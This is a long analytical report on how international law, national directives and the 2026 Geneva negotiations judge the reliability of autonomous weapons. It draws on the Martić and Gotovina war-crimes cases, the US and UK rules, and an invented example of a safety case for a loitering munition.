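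The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a commander expects a drone attack to kill three civilians. That might not be excessive if the attack would destroy the headquarters of an enemy offensive, but it very probably would be if the target were one parked supply truck. A fixed limit on civilian deaths per attack would therefore be either too strict for the headquarters or too lax for the truck.

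Article 57 adds a duty to take precautions. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. This makes part of the legal standard comparative. If a second drone would achieve the same result with one expected civilian death instead of three, the commander must use it if feasible, even if three deaths would have been proportionate. The arrival of a better drone could therefore make the first one unlawful for the same mission, though the first drone's own reliability has not changed.

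### In some or all circumstances

States also have to examine a weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of the Protocol, reproduced in the ICRC's guide to weapons reviews, applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

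If the reviewers find that every use of the weapon would be unlawful, the state has to reject it. If only some uses would be, the state can adopt the weapon but must not use it in those circumstances, which it can help ensure by, for example, attaching conditions to the approval. For a drone that dives on radars, the reviewers might allow launches over open sea, but over land only after staff have checked the search area for civilian transmitters. Such an approval covers the drone together with a procedure, and is little evidence of what would happen if a unit dropped the procedure.

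The result also depends on which treaties bind the state. Lithuania has left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so its reviewers no longer have to apply that treaty's ban, although the bomblets are no more reliable than before. The reviewers would still have to apply Additional Protocol I.

According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, quoted in its guide, the review concerns a weapon's "normal or expected use". A state need not foresee every misuse, because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. This limit is sensible, since otherwise no rifle would pass. But the limit also lets an army choose a favourable setting, by telling the reviewers that a drone is for desert battles when its war plans are for cities. The reviewers can guard against this by asking about the war plans, the training exercises and the number of drones on order.

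UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) catalogues realistic settings in which forces might use such weapons for targeting. If reviewers use scenarios written by outsiders, the army has less control over which settings they consider.

### Who has to review weapons

Every state that has joined Additional Protocol I must carry out these reviews. According to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, the vast majority of states have joined, and some states outside the Protocol also have review procedures. The United States is one of them, and *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes its practice at the time. Before a proposed autonomous capability could enter development, its sponsor had to weigh the risks against the benefits, and officials then checked whether the plan for using the weapon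 complied with policy and with national and international law. Authorised lawyers also had to review the intended purchase.

States outside the Protocol may still have a similar duty. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) argues that Article 36 is not new law, because states already had a customary duty to carry out their legal obligations in good faith. This has some merit, because a state that may not use indiscriminate weapons can hardly obey the ban without checking whether its weapons are indiscriminate. The argument supports a duty to check better than it supports a duty to follow Article 36's particular procedure.

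Some delegates at the conference that drafted the Protocol proposed an international committee to assess weapons, but the Protocol left the task to each state. Sweden and Norway set up their own bodies to do this. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its findings, so outsiders often cannot tell how much evidence the reviewers had or how demanding they were.

### Why reviewers need evidence about crews

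The ICRC notes that states have committed themselves to "rigorous and multidisciplinary review" of new weapons. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers need engineers to explain the test results and people who know how crews behave, as well as a lawyer to read the manual.

This is because Article 36 concerns a weapon's *employment*. Suppose legal reviewers examine a drone whose operator must approve each attack. In the earlier example of a human check, precision was about 90 percent with one checker and 55 percent with another, although the software was the same. Legal reviewers who had only the software's score couldn't predict which result the army would get. They would want to see trials with ordinary crews, and to know how much time operators have for each decision and what information the screen shows.

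It also matters whether a crew's failure counts as misuse. A soldier who deliberately sends a drone into a market misuses it, and the reviewers need not plan for that. But if trained operators regularly approve false alarms because they have five seconds to decide, the army can expect people to use the weapon that way. The exemption for misuse shouldn't let reviewers assume that operators will perform better than they did in trials.

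### Updates and networks

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not specify when a software update makes an old weapon new. If an update lets a radar-hunting drone also attack trucks, the case for another review is strong, because the drone now has to make distinctions that nobody has examined. If the update only corrects the battery display, another review would achieve little. Cases between these are harder, such as when engineers retrain the software to recognise the same tanks in snow. The software's purpose stays the same, but it may start to mistake snow ploughs for tanks.

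An army could repeat the full legal review after every change, but if it updates its drones each week, a dangerous fault might stay in place while the fix waits for review. The army could instead let engineers install any update that passes agreed tests and leaves the targets, places and crew's tasks unchanged, and send all other updates back for review. The reviewers would then have approved a procedure for changing the weapon as well as the weapon itself, and the value of their approval would depend on the quality of the tests.

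This solution doesn't work for software that keeps changing itself during use, which Lundgren and Wood consider almost certainly impossible to test adequately. Their view is persuasive for a drone that could rewrite its own rules for choosing targets, but less so for one that only learns to save fuel in strong winds, if engineers can show that this learning never affects what it attacks.

In a network, reviewers might approve every component separately and never consider the combination that carries out an attack. Suppose an army has ten kinds of sensor, five analysis programs and eight kinds of weapon, and any sensor can feed any program and any program can direct any weapon. Those 23 components allow 400 combinations of one sensor, one program and one weapon. Reviewers could examine the riskiest combinations and forbid the army to connect the rest.

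It is also unclear which components need a review. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that, under the definition adopted in Geneva, equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it is *capable* of feeding one. A surveillance satellite could then come under Article 36, and Sari thinks it is unclear whether the delegates intended this. The Chair of the Geneva group said the adopted wording meant the same as the narrower wording it replaced. A reviewer could avoid the dispute by asking whether a fault in the component could change what the weapon attacks. If so, the reviewer needs evidence about the component whether or not it is legally part of the weapon.

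### Rockets over Zagreb

Courts have rarely had to decide how inaccurate a weapon may lawfully be, but the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) considered the question in two cases about attacks in Croatia in 1995. Neither case involved autonomous weapons.

Milan Martić was president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a self-declared Serb state inside Croatia. On 1 May 1995 Croatian forces attacked part of Krajina. Over the next two days Martić's forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, the Croatian capital. According to the ICTY, the rockets killed seven people and wounded more than 200.

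The Orkan is unguided, and its main military use is against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets. It released them 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, and they came down over about two hectares. Each bomblet threw out 420 steel pellets that could kill at ten metres. The rocket's error grows with distance. The launchers stood 47 to 51 kilometres from the city, at about the limit of the rocket's range. The trial judges found that at that distance the rocket could stray about 1,000 metres in any direction.

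Martić's defence was that the rockets were aimed at military targets, including the Ministry of Defence, which occupied a site of about 300 by 400 metres. A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers about 314 hectares, and the ministry's site covers 12. If a rocket aimed at the ministry were equally likely to arrive anywhere in that circle, it would have about a 4 percent chance of releasing its bomblets above the site. The real chance would be higher, because rockets tend to fall nearer the aim point than the edge, but most would probably still miss. Of the three targets that his forces listed after the first day, only Zagreb's airport was hit, by one bomblet in a parking lot.

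The trial judges concluded that it did not matter whether there were military targets in Zagreb, because the Orkan rocket could not hit specific targets "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in the specific instance", as the ICTY appeal judgment of October 2008 summarises their reasoning. Martić argued on appeal that the rocket was precise even at long range, that his targets were large and that many armies had used similar weapons. The Appeals Chamber upheld only two of his points, neither of which concerned Zagreb, so this part of his conviction stood.

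The judges were inconsistent about whether they were condemning the rocket or its use. The trial judges wrote that the Orkan *is* an indiscriminate weapon, though they went on to describe its effects in densely populated areas. The appeal judges described the trial finding as being that Martić's forces had *used* it as one. The second description fits the evidence better. If the same rocket had been fired from the same range at an armoured division spread over several square kilometres of empty plain, the military objective would have been as large as the rocket's error.

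The case therefore supports judging the weapon together with its users and setting, but that judgment depends on a measurement of the device. The judges needed firing tables and expert evidence on the rocket's dispersion to show that it was unfit for use against Zagreb. The case does not set a reliability threshold. An error of 1,000 metres was far too large for an attack on a ministry in a capital city, but the judges did not have to decide whether 300 metres would have been acceptable.

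### The 200-metre rule

In August 1995 the Croatian army recaptured most of the Krajina region. General Ante Gotovina commanded its forces in the southern part, and his artillery shelled Knin and three smaller towns. According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, the trial judges found that 600 shells hit Knin on the first day and 300 on the second.

The judges had to work out whether the gunners had aimed at military targets and missed, or had shelled the towns as a whole. They assumed that any shell that landed within 200 metres of a military target had been aimed at it, and treated impacts farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. That evidence was an important part of the case against Gotovina, whom they sentenced to 24 years in prison.

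Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* reproduces the parts of the appeal judgment on the evidence. Three witnesses had estimated artillery error.

| Witness | What he described | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings | 155-millimetre guns at 14.5 kilometres | 18–60 metres |
| Marko Rajčić | The Croatian army's 130-millimetre guns | 70–75 metres |
| Andrew Leslie | The Croatian army's artillery on its first shot | 400 metres |

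None of them had suggested 200 metres. Konings had said that accuracy falls with distance and also depends on factors such as wind speed and air temperature. Where the trial judges had established the distance, the Croatian guns were 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres farther from their targets than the guns in his example. The army had also fired BM-21 rockets, which are less precise than the guns. Only Leslie had estimated the rockets' error. The trial judges had declined to rely on him, partly because he had not explicitly accounted for the factors that Konings listed, but they had not accounted for those factors either.

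The prosecution argued that the 200-metre margin was generous to Gotovina because it was more than twice the error that Rajčić and Konings had described. But all five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had derived the figure wrongly, according to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*. IWPR quotes them as calling the trial judgment "devoid of any specific reasoning" on how the trial judges had reached the margin.

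The prosecution pointed out that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target. Three of the five judges answered that the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles, and that without a dependable estimate of error, even these distant impacts left reasonable doubt. The same majority acquitted Gotovina and his co-accused, Mladen Markač, in November 2012.

Judges Fausto Pocar and Carmel Agius dissented. SENSE reports that Pocar asked whether the majority thought the correct standard was 400 metres, 100 metres or zero. Agius thought the majority had in effect made the margin unlimited, so that it would be practically impossible to call any attack indiscriminate.

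An invented example shows that both sides had a point. Suppose gunners aim 900 shells at lawful targets and the errors follow the usual bell curve in every direction. If half the shells land within 75 metres of their targets, only about 7 of the 900 will miss by more than 200 metres. If half land within 150 metres, about 260 will. The majority was right to demand evidence for the figure, because one can infer little about the gunners' intentions from the number of distant craters without knowing how accurate the guns were. Pocar was also right that courts need some way to judge distant impacts, and proper data for each weapon and distance would provide one. With the more accurate guns, for example, 100 distant craters would be hard to explain as misses.

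The trial judges used the 200-metre figure to infer where people had aimed, not to limit how inaccurate a lawful weapon may be. The case did not establish that armies may use weapons with an error of 200 or 400 metres, nor did it reject numbers in general. It does show that a figure taken from one weapon, at one distance and in one kind of weather, cannot simply be applied to other weapons, distances or weather. A regulator who allowed every autonomous weapon a false-positive rate of 1 percent would have the same difficulty justifying that number.

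The rules of criminal trials also affected the outcome. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so missing data about the guns helped the accused. A weapons review has a different purpose, and missing data should count against the weapon when it is reviewed before an attack. If reviewers don't know how often a drone misidentifies ambulances, they have a reason to withhold approval until somebody finds out.

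### What a commander must know

Article 57 requires people who decide on an attack to verify its target and estimate the harm to civilians, as far as feasible. To make that estimate for an autonomous weapon, they need to know what it tends to mistake for a target in conditions like those of the attack, how many civilians it is likely to encounter and whether anyone can stop it. They don't need to understand its code or know its precise error rate.

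A commander needs to know more than a drone's false-positive rate to decide whether to use it. Suppose a commander sends a drone with a false-positive rate of 2 percent to attack military trucks on a road where 50 civilian cars pass every hour. If the drone searches for six minutes, it will meet about 5 civilian cars, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.1. If it searches for three hours, it will meet about 150 civilian cars and wrongly attack about 3.

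The commander also has to know how certain the figure is. A drone that made no mistakes on 299 different civilian cars in tests may still have a false-positive rate of almost 1 percent, which would mean one or two wrongful attacks in three hours. The Protocol refers to the harm that people may *expect*, but does not specify whether they should use the most likely figure or a cautious one. The cautious figure is easier to defend when the most likely one rests on a few tests in good weather.

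Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The crew of a remotely piloted drone can do this when a column of refugees appears on the road. If nobody can recall the autonomous drone, its commander has to allow for refugees before launch, or choose a search so short that they are unlikely to arrive during it.

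As with Wood's drone in the command centre, the legal assessment of the three cars depends on whether the whole search is one attack or each strike is a separate attack. If the search is one attack, the cars are incidental harm to be weighed against the military advantage. If each strike is separate, hitting a family car that is alone on the road brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. The commander would then have to argue that the strike was an honest mistake, made despite every feasible precaution.

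That defence is harder for this commander to make than for a pilot who misidentifies a car. The pilot believes that the car is a military vehicle. The commander knows before launch that, on the figures above, the drone has about a 95 percent chance of wrongly attacking at least one civilian car, though not which cars it will hit. A general who orders a large artillery campaign can be just as sure that some civilians will die, and this does not by itself make the campaign unlawful. But the drone, unlike the shells, would select the civilians' cars as its targets.

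### Responsibility for known errors

In Martić's case, the rocket's known inaccuracy helped to prove intent. The trial judges held that they could infer a direct attack on civilians from the rocket's indiscriminate character, and that Martić had known its effects. Martić answered that he lacked the military knowledge to evaluate the rocket and had not chosen it. The prosecution replied that even if he had been unaware of its nature on the first day, he would have known by the second. The trial judges also found that extensive media coverage had left no doubt about its effects by then.

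The same reasoning could apply to autonomous weapons. If a drone unexpectedly strikes an ambulance near a hospital, the commander may have a good excuse. That excuse is much weaker if he has read the report of the strike and then launches more drones with the same software near the same hospital.

The Case Matrix Network lists the use of a weapon that is difficult to guide accurately as evidence that can help prove an intention to attack civilians. It would seldom be enough alone. Martić had also threatened to shell Zagreb months before the attack and boasted about it afterwards. The evidence of intent would be much weaker against a commander who used an unreliable drone after trying to keep civilians away.

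The Case Matrix Network, discussing attacks on protected buildings, comments that recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk without good reason, may not be sufficient for a conviction under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge, which includes awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who accepts a 95 percent chance of striking some unknown civilian car comes close to having that awareness, but it is unclear whether judges would treat a statistical forecast as knowledge. At a 5 percent chance, a conviction on this basis seems unlikely.

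States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation if it violates the Protocol. A state that adopts a new weapon without any review also breaches Article 36, even if the weapon never harms a civilian.

A malfunction does not automatically put the state in breach of the law of war. If engineers tested a drone properly, commanders respected the conditions of use and a rare fault then caused a death, the state could argue that it had taken every feasible precaution. That argument would be much weaker if the state's own tests had revealed the fault. Suppose the procurement office knew that the drone mistook ambulances for troop carriers at dusk but left this out of the manual. Commanders who launched the drone at dusk may have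 acted reasonably on what they had been told, but the state knew of the fault and did not warn them.

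## What do governments require before an autonomous weapon is fielded?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons but lets them decide how much testing a weapon needs. Individual states therefore set most of the detailed requirements, and the United States has published some of the fullest. States have also spent years in Geneva trying to agree on common requirements. In September 2026 they adopted a text that keeps the idea that people must be able to understand a weapon's effects, but according to Human Rights Watch, they removed references to predictability and reliability.

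### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as issued in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and the appropriate level of judgment may differ between a ship's interceptor and a drone over a town.

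Before the military fields a weapon, realistic tests have to show that it functions as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their behaviour once they see how the weapon works. A team playing the enemy could, for example, put every tank under netting that fools the software. The directive requires testing only against realistic and practicable countermeasures, so testers have to judge which ones an enemy could manage.

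The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further instructions from the operator. If the enemy has jammed a drone's link, the drone can only break off. Such limits protect civilians even if the software never improves, because a drone encounters fewer civilians in a shorter search.

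Designers have to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures, but these aims can conflict. Suppose one drone malfunctions on 1 mission in 100 and makes ten wrongful attacks each time before anyone can stop it. Another malfunctions on 4 missions in 100 but shuts down after one wrongful attack each time. Over 100 missions, the first would make about ten wrongful attacks and the second about four, although the second malfunctions four times as often. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but it requires testing that is adequate given how bad an unintended attack would be. This resembles Simpson and Müller's proposed "tolerance level", except that nobody has to state the level.

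Operators and commanders must have training in what the weapon can and cannot do. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the weapon's status, and make clear how to switch its functions on and off. After a software change, engineers must check that the safety features still work.

Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Much of what Aegis and Patriot do fits this exemption, so two of the best-documented accidents involved weapons of a kind that may not need this review. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is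 an urgent military need.

The directive mainly calls for judging the weapon together with its users and setting, since it covers the opponent, the commander's intentions and the crew's training as well as the machine. Yet most of its requirements depend on measurements of the device. For example, nobody can tell whether a drone will stay within its area without testing its navigation.

### Tests with typical soldiers

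US federal law also requires operational testing. It defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". A major weapons programme may not go beyond a small first production run until the military has completed such a test. The contractor's employees generally may not take part unless the military plans to have them operate or support the weapon in combat.

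This prevents a manufacturer from relying on tests run with its own engineers at the controls. If ordinary operators tend to defer to the software, the test should include operators who do.

Testing with a few typical users may still give a misleading result. Suppose 90 of an army's 100 crews approve 10 percent of the false alarms they see, while the other ten approve 80 percent. If testers pick one crew at random, they have a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. But if every crew sees the same number of false alarms, the ten weak crews will make almost half of the wrongful attacks. The army would need to test many crews and measure how much their results vary.

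The law also applies mainly to the most expensive programmes. An army that buys cheap drones in small batches may stay below the cost threshold, in which case the law covers them only if the Pentagon's test director decides to include them.

### Britain, Russia and Israel

The British Ministry of Defence published ethical principles for military AI in 2022 and working rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. The principle on reliability requires a system to meet its design and deployment criteria, and people to keep checking its performance, particularly when it learns or enters a new context. The principle is about the device, but the intended use determines what it has to do. The 2022 policy also ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording allows people to exercise control before launch.

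Russian and Israeli diplomats have revealed some of their governments' views in Geneva. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the Russian delegate wanted to remove the term "rules of engagement" from the text because Russia uses other documents for that purpose. A week after the group adopted its report, Russia said states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Israel asked the group to delete the clause on reliability.

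Such statements show what a government will accept in an international text, but not what its army does before fielding a weapon. The United States also asked the group to delete the reliability clause, although its own directive requires weapons to function as anticipated.

### The draft of December 2025

The Geneva group worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, first proposed in 2024. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, was provisional because states would not treat any part of it as agreed until they had agreed on all of it.

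That draft used both ways of judging a weapon. One clause concerned the weapon itself, prohibiting "in all circumstances" the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. Another prohibited using weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires "in the circumstances of their use". Under this second clause, a radar-hunting drone might be lawful over open sea but unlawful near an airport.

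The draft had also included a clause against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, except the few that states need for training and countermeasures. That clause could have stopped such a weapon before it reached any user. The chair removed the clause on 3 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and others regretted the removal. A rule that covers only use does less to control transfers, because an exporter could leave legal compliance to the buyer.

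Other clauses of the draft recommended that states restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The limit on attacks usefully supplements the limits on time and place, since a drone that can attack only three times can make at most three wrongful attacks, however bad its software is. The draft also recommended restricting autonomous weapons to military objects and preventing them from significantly changing their mission parameters without human intervention.

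States should also make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, through testing, "realistic simulations" and training for commanders and operators. They should take measures against automation bias "as much as possible". The draft included no way to measure whether those measures work, though an army could count how many of the software's false alarms its operators approve.

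The words "reliability" and "predictability" do not appear in the December draft. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots supported the clause on understanding a weapon's effects but pointed out that this understanding also depends on predictability and reliability.

### Four words that came and went

By the time the group met for its final week, the draft required weapons to be reliable, predictable, explainable and traceable, but all four words were later removed.

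| | December 2025 | 2 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Adopted text, according to Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictable | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traceable | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explainable | No | Yes | No | No |

On 2 September, several delegations wanted to soften the clause without removing it. Australia, Singapore and Japan asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Singapore said several delegations had questioned what standard of predictability and reliability the clause required. Australia gave the most useful answer in the United Nations transcript of the session. It wanted systems predictable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that their effects comply with the law. By that standard, the same drone could be predictable enough for an attack on a warship but not for an attack in a town, so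 Australia was in effect proposing an embedded assessment.

Britain objected to the word "traceable" because, its delegate explained, the technical term usually refers to reconstructing how an AI system reached its output, including the data behind it, and not to finding the person responsible for a weapon. The next day Pakistan defended the word because it saw no way to ensure accountability without traceability. Delegates who disagreed about the word were not always using it in the same sense, but the two senses are connected, since investigators who can't reconstruct what a drone's software did will find it hard to say whether the programmer, the crew or the commander was at fault.

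The chair's revised draft on the morning of 3 September kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". That afternoon the United States said it had a "more fundamental concern" with the clause and would prefer to delete it. It was willing to work with the concepts but expected this to take much more work. It also wanted the surrounding paragraphs to state that their purpose was compliance with the law of war. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what standards the words set or how they related to the law.

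Turkey wanted "adequately" to apply to predictability too, but did not ask for deletion. It argued that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law without being able to predict a weapon's effects, for instance to assess collateral damage. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the concepts. Six more delegations were waiting to speak when the chair postponed the matter.

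The next evening the group stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. The last three words must have been removed within about a day and a half. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text in general, but in the public session on 3 September, the United States and Israel were the ones that called for removing this clause.

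The objection that the words had no agreed standard is fair. A delegate from Nottingham University, who wanted to keep the words, also said it was unclear what "adequately reliable" meant and proposed definitions. She defined reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects. This is close to the engineering definition but omits the stated conditions, which she mentioned only when defining predictability and explainability. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy her definition with a success rate measured on a test range on a calm day.

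The words have no agreed standard, but that is a better reason to define them than to delete them. The law of war also uses "feasible" and "excessive" without numerical thresholds, and commanders have to apply both.

### Can the idea survive without the word?

On 2 September, Utrecht University's delegate, who also spoke for a law institute in the Asia-Pacific, suggested that the text could omit labels such as "reliable" if it contained the requirements behind them. She thought it largely did already. In her view, the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability. The clauses on testing, biased data and the stability of a system's performance covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand a weapon covered explainability.

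Her argument works better for predictability than for reliability. Suppose a commander knows from thorough tests that a drone wrongly attacks 5 percent of the civilian vehicles it meets. He can anticipate its effects quite well, even though it is unreliable at telling civilian vehicles from military ones. The law may still forbid him to use it on a busy road. But the duty to understand the drone's effects would not by itself require the army to fix it or refuse to buy it.

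She thought the text covered traceability least, and proposed that states keep operational logs so they could review how a weapon had functioned. Investigators with such logs would no longer have to work from debris, as King and colleagues did in Lebanon. With complete logs, an army could compare the number of vehicles a drone attacked with the number it examined and left alone. It would still need to find out which vehicles were civilian, because the software would not have labeled its own mistakes.

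The clauses this argument relied on were in dispute. An earlier draft had called for tests in "variable" environments, and Utrecht University's delegate warned that without that word an army could test in too few environments. The ICRC suggested the word "representative". Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might establish how a weapon would perform. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Russia proposed a shorter clause that still called for realistic simulations in "the expected operational environments".

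Whether tests must be "representative" or held in "expected" environments could affect what an army learns. Suppose a drone misidentifies 1 percent of civilian vehicles in summer and 8 percent in snow, and meets a third of its civilian vehicles in snow. Its overall error rate is then about 3.3 percent, but a summer trial would show 1 percent. "Representative" tests would include snow in the right proportion, while tests in "expected" environments would include it only if the army acknowledged that it expected to fight in winter.

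In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Mr in den Bosch summarised what the group had adopted. He described a range of measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". The text also calls for control and human judgement to ensure that people comply with the law.

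The remaining requirements therefore mainly concern the weapon together with its users and setting. People must be able to understand what the weapon will do in the circumstances, but no clause expressly requires the device itself to be reliable. France's list of points the group still had to work out included reviews of modified weapons, limits on how far a system may change its own mission, and the technical characteristics of tests.

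The December draft asked states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks targets. On 3 September Russia called the equivalent clause redundant, and the United States said it could not accept it. The following week the United States said the group had run out of time on the review of modifications. For now, each state decides when an update calls for a new review. This is a serious gap for judging reliability, because software changes are one of the main ways a test result becomes out of date.

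The measures on bias became a little firmer in the last days. A draft had asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as feasible", which Switzerland thought gave them too much flexibility. The United States and Britain proposed dropping the qualifier, and the chair agreed. But the verb was still "should", though Ukraine had asked for "must" because it considers bias mitigation part of the duty to take precautions.

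The text may not add to states' obligations, even where it says "must". Turkey stated for the record that it read "must" as referring to obligations each state already has, and that the text creates no new ones. It also said that references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control over a weapon. Other delegations described the text as a basis for future work, not a treaty.

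### An instrument by 2028

The group's report went to the convention's review conference in November 2026. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 parties, a majority, but the convention decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal.

Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland was open to a mix of binding and non-binding rules. France said it could accept negotiations but would also work towards another mandate if states could not agree. India preferred more structured deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", and Britain asked for one with broad support.

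Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States wanted the experts to clarify how existing law applies and which measures would help states comply. It also wanted more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical issues. Subgroups could suit the subject of reliability, since diplomats in a plenary session are unlikely to settle how many trials a weapon needs.

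Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed during the conference. He favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the hallways. A clear majority first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", then to a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with both phrases removed.

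The group of experts now has two years to develop this instrument. Anews reports that the group can also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, around 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

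The decision does not settle how to judge a weapon. The wording that states adopted does not mention reliability and no longer refers to prohibitions and restrictions. But the experts could restore the deleted clause. In September, Ireland wanted to preserve the clause's concepts for "our successors". The United States objected, partly on the grounds that the concepts needed more work, and the group now has two years to do that work.

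## What would a reliability standard for the whole system contain?

A reliability standard for a whole system would specify the weapon's task, the conditions and crews it is suitable for, the failures that count against it and the point at which an army must stop using it. British and American rules require much of this but leave the numbers to the officials who approve each weapon. Suppose an army wants to buy a small loitering munition that finds and attacks armoured vehicles without further human approval. The munition, the standard and its limits are invented, and a government would have to justify its own figures.

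The army could set out its evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that when qualified crews use the munition within its limits, fewer than 2 percent of its attacks hit anything other than an enemy armoured vehicle. Separate claims about the device, the crews and the conditions would support it, each with its own evidence. If a critic shows that every trial took place in summer, readers can see which claims lose their support. But the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so someone else has to look for gaps in the argument.

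The safety case can be shorter if the munition uses machine learning for fewer functions. Nagy and Miller list 31 root causes of failure in machine learning, from mislabelled training data to operators who rely on the system too much. They also count at least 15 weapon functions that might use machine learning, which makes at least 465 combinations to examine. The safety case for a munition that uses machine learning only to recognise targets has to cover 31 of these combinations.

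### The task and the conditions of use

The UN disarmament institute's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes two ways to analyse a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). Planners can take an existing weapon and ask how they could lawfully use it in a given battle, or they can start from the intended use and work out what the weapon must be able to do. Starting from the use makes it harder for a manufacturer to define the task around whatever its software already does well.

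The munition's task is to find and strike enemy tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles. "Armoured vehicles" alone would be too broad, since some are ambulances. The task leaves out military trucks, although they are lawful targets, because they look too much like civilian ones.

The army may use the munition only in daylight, over open farmland or desert. Each munition may search at most four square kilometres for at most 20 minutes, and a crew may launch no more than four before seeing the results. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, calls for limits of this kind in space, time or function. It also warns against expecting AI to be reliable outside the operating context it was designed for.

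Another condition is that the crew must expect no more than two other vehicles in the search area for every armoured one. Suppose that with this mix, the munition misidentifies its target in 1 percent of its attacks. On a road with 20 other vehicles for every armoured one, the same software would misidentify its target in about 9 percent of attacks.

### A qualified crew

*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Royal Navy approves equipment and people separately. One authority certifies that equipment is "safe to operate", and another makes sure that its users "operate safely". The paper compares this with British roads, where a car needs a test certificate and its driver needs a licence. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two approvals together form the safety case.

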